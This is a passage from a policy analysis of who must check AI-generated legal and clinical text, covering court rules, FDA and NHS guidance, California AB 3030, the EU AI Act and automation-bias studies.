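Because the rule mentions "editing", a lawyer who asked only for better wording can no longer argue that it was meant only for research. But the duty applies to material "produced by generative AI", and the lawyers in the Connecticut case did not know that ChatGPT had produced any. To be sure of complying, a lawyer therefore has to check her citations after the last edit.

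The rule also lists citations, authorities and evidence, but not descriptions of what a case decided. A lawyer facing possible sanctions in a Connecticut trademark dispute told a federal judge that quotations must be exact and "every paraphrase of law faithful to its source". This broader standard of faithfulness applies to the lawyer, not to the tool.

Section 4-9 seems to combine a strict duty with a more lenient one. *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026* (Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, 2026) quotes a clause under which anyone who files a document represents that they have made "good faith, diligent efforts" to comply. A careful lawyer who missed one altered quotation could argue that she had made such efforts.

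In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales considered two cases of false citations in *Ayinde v Haringey*. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical measures to make sure lawyers follow it. This gives firms a reason to control the AI tools their lawyers use, for example by switching off general-purpose models.

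### Medical advice that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Its current guidance on software that helps professionals make medical decisions is *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how the FDA interprets a binding 2016 statute.

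Under the statute, such software is not regulated as a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

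The FDA recognises that this ability has limits. It defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and says the bias grows when they have to act quickly. Software for urgent decisions therefore does not qualify for the exemption, nor does software that advises patients.

The FDA guidance also recommends that developers help professionals check the software's output by explaining in plain language what information the software requires, how they developed it and how well it performed in tests. The output should identify missing or unexpected data. The court rules in Connecticut and New York place no similar duty on the company that supplies a lawyer's editing tool.

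One FDA example close to the choice between faithfulness and invention is a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report and adds a recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against the program if a professional reviews and finalises the report. The program remains under the FDA's oversight if nobody can verify that the information behind the recommendation comes from accepted sources. The agency therefore does not prohibit additions, but it considers where they come from.

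### Generative devices and changes to them

The FDA has no final policy for medical devices that use generative AI. It published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, and its web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments.

The FDA's discussion paper comes closer than any of the court rules to having a regulator directly judge the balance between faithfulness and invention. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, quotes a proposal to evaluate the final device "as configured and intended to be deployed for real-world use". The FDA would then assess the deployer's instructions and settings as part of the device. The proposed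 tests would count both false confidence and excessive refusals as failures, and would count sending every patient to the emergency department as harm. In the decision model's terms, the FDA would be measuring both *L₁* and *L₂* errors.

Under the proposal, a tool's risk would also depend on who can check its output. Patient-facing tools might count as riskier because patients cannot easily judge the output, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a tool's advice any less directive.

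For AI devices in general, the FDA already has a way to approve changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which should describe the planned modifications and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them (FDA, 2024). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The current version of this guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final.

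Such a plan works less well when another company makes the change. A device manufacturer may rent its language model from a maker that updates it on its own schedule. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA would still hold the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device, and that the agency has asked how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to updates. Model makers could, but would not have to, file confidential information about their models with the FDA. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) adds that existing quality rules require new checks after a design change, but a generative device's performance may drift even when its design has not changed.

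It is uncertain how many products these ideas would affect. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics says the agency cleared a product with a language model in December 2025. It describes the product as conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, so the department and Innolitics may define "generative" differently. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, said most generative tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to functions such as administration.

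### Clinical notes and messages to patients

Note-taking tools are a good example of products near that boundary. NHS England issued its first guidance on them in April 2025 (HTN, *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption*, 2025) and a second version in March 2026 (Ashfords, *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS*, 2026). The third version, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, divides responsibility among suppliers, health organisations and clinicians.

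Suppliers must build in safeguards that keep output within the product's intended use. Organisations train staff, audit the notes and collect performance data independently of the manufacturer. Clinicians review and approve each output before anyone acts on it. NHS England warns that a user's instructions can unintentionally push a tool beyond its intended purpose, for instance into suggesting a diagnosis. Clinicians can therefore change the style of a note, but the supplier is supposed to limit how much their instructions can change what the tool does.

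NHS England's guidance suggests asking whether a product's summaries are extractive (taken directly from the transcript) or abstractive (combining information into new text). Abstractive summaries leave more room for invention, but the guidance doesn't require either kind. It also suggests asking how long the supplier keeps the recording, which a clinician may need in order to check a note.

NHS England keeps a register of suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. If no other party is clearly liable for an error, or the supplier lacks enough insurance, liability may fall on the NHS organisation treating the patient. That organisation can still sue the supplier, and NHS England advises agreeing in the contract how to divide liability. SSLMCs, a body for family doctors, reports that a June 2025 notice placed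 liability for products that don't meet NHS standards on the organisation or individual clinician using them.

California's law AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. The law doesn't limit what the AI may write, but the message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

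### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties in the most detail, but its main provisions cover only "high-risk" systems. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must supply instructions that explain the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

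This would give the parties a workable rule for settings. A hospital could use any setting the instructions allowed, but if it substantially altered the system, it would be responsible for the result as if it had built the system. However, most writing assistants fall outside these provisions. The high-risk list covers medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale and tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not tools that help lawyers write briefs.

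Since August 2025, the Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limits. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. These duties may therefore not yet apply to a hospital or court, even if the original start date has passed.

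The Act provides for fines but mostly leaves compensation to other laws. A separate EU directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim from a manufacturer for injury or damaged property, so a patient harmed by an invented instruction might have a claim. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as money a client loses because of an invented precedent.

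### Who sets, who checks and who answers

| Rule | Who may change settings | Who must check | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA opinion, New York and Connecticut rules | Not addressed | The lawyer, or in the two states anyone who files | The same person, though in Connecticut the client can lose the case |
| English High Court | Not addressed | The lawyer, under measures set by the firm or chambers | The lawyer, and its leaders for their own failures |
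| FDA guidance on decision support | The developer, within the four conditions | The health professional | Not addressed |
| FDA rules for authorised AI devices | The manufacturer, within its authorised plan for planned changes | The manufacturer tests the device | The manufacturer answers to the FDA |
| NHS England guidance | The clinician, within the supplier's safeguards | The clinician checks notes and the organisation audits them | Possibly the organisation by default |
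| California AB 3030 | Not addressed | Nobody, but review removes the need for a notice | The clinic or doctor answers to state authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The deployer, within the provider's instructions | People assigned by the deployer | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties |

A professional duty to check does little to determine who should control the settings. The same duty can exist whether the deployer hides them, the maker changes them without notice, or the user chooses them herself.

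### Whether professionals catch the errors

Defenders of the professional duty point out that it is not new. DeRosa (2026), in *Conn.'s Proposed AI Rule Not A Shock To Attys*, reports that Connecticut lawyers saw the rule as a natural extension of their existing duty to verify research. A lawyer also knows the purpose of her brief, can look up a case, and may lose her licence if she misleads a court. Unlike a rule about a model's temperature setting, a rule about her conduct stays relevant when the technology changes.

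The evidence that professionals catch errors is much weaker than the argument that they should. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA for citing only one article, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. The criticism is fair, but newer experiments support the concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from about 82 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

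Reading a mammogram is different from checking a paragraph, so a closer test is *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), led by Biro. In it, 20 primary care doctors used AI drafts to answer simulated patient messages. Four drafts contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent 35 to 45 per cent of the flawed drafts unedited. In California, a message that a doctor had read and sent this way would not need a notice that AI wrote it, so the patient would have less reason to question it.

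The experiment was a small simulation, with no real patient or licence at risk. But if doctors in the Californian trial of an AI scribe missed errors at the same rate, about 125 of the roughly 190 notes with potentially serious hallucinations would have entered the record uncorrected.

No comparable experiment measures how often lawyers catch inventions when they know a court may punish them for missing one. Law360 reports that a federal judge ordered a Connecticut lawyer to take classes because a brief contained AI-generated quotations. A few months earlier, he had been ordered to pay $500 for fake citations. One case can't show that penalties fail, especially since the second brief may have been filed before the first penalty.

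Checking probably works best where a professional can simply look something up, so a duty to check protects better against made-up precedents than against false descriptions of real cases or subtle changes of meaning.

### Penalties and hidden settings

A penalty also has less effect if courts seldom notice the error. In the decision model's main example, the user bore 5 of the 100 units of loss from an unwanted invention and preferred the faithful default only once her share exceeded 9. If a court notices a share *d* of inventions and imposes a penalty worth *S* units to her, she will prefer the faithful default when

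$$5 + dS > 9 \iff S > \frac{4}{d}$$

A penalty of just over 8 units is enough if courts notice half of all inventions, but it has to exceed 80 if they notice one in 20.

This may help explain why Connecticut threatens such severe sanctions. They include a nonsuit, which ends a claimant's case, and a default judgment, which decides the case for the other side. But both fall on the client, who may not have known that her lawyer used AI. A fine or suspension would put more of the loss on the lawyer, who could have checked the AI's output.

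Critics have a stronger objection when someone else chose the setting. New York expects a lawyer to understand her tool's limitations, but the deployer knows its hidden instructions and the maker knows when the model has changed. The lawyer cannot learn either of these things by reading the finished brief more carefully. A hospital is in a better position because it can demand test results and notice of changes before it signs a contract. Even so, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

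A lawyer could meet her duty to check more easily if the deployer had duties too. Suppose her brief cites 40 cases and each takes five minutes to verify, so a full check takes 200 minutes. If she has already verified them all and reliable software lists the only two that the final edit changed, she can check those in ten minutes. The court rules in Connecticut and New York give her the same responsibility whether or not her tool provides that list.
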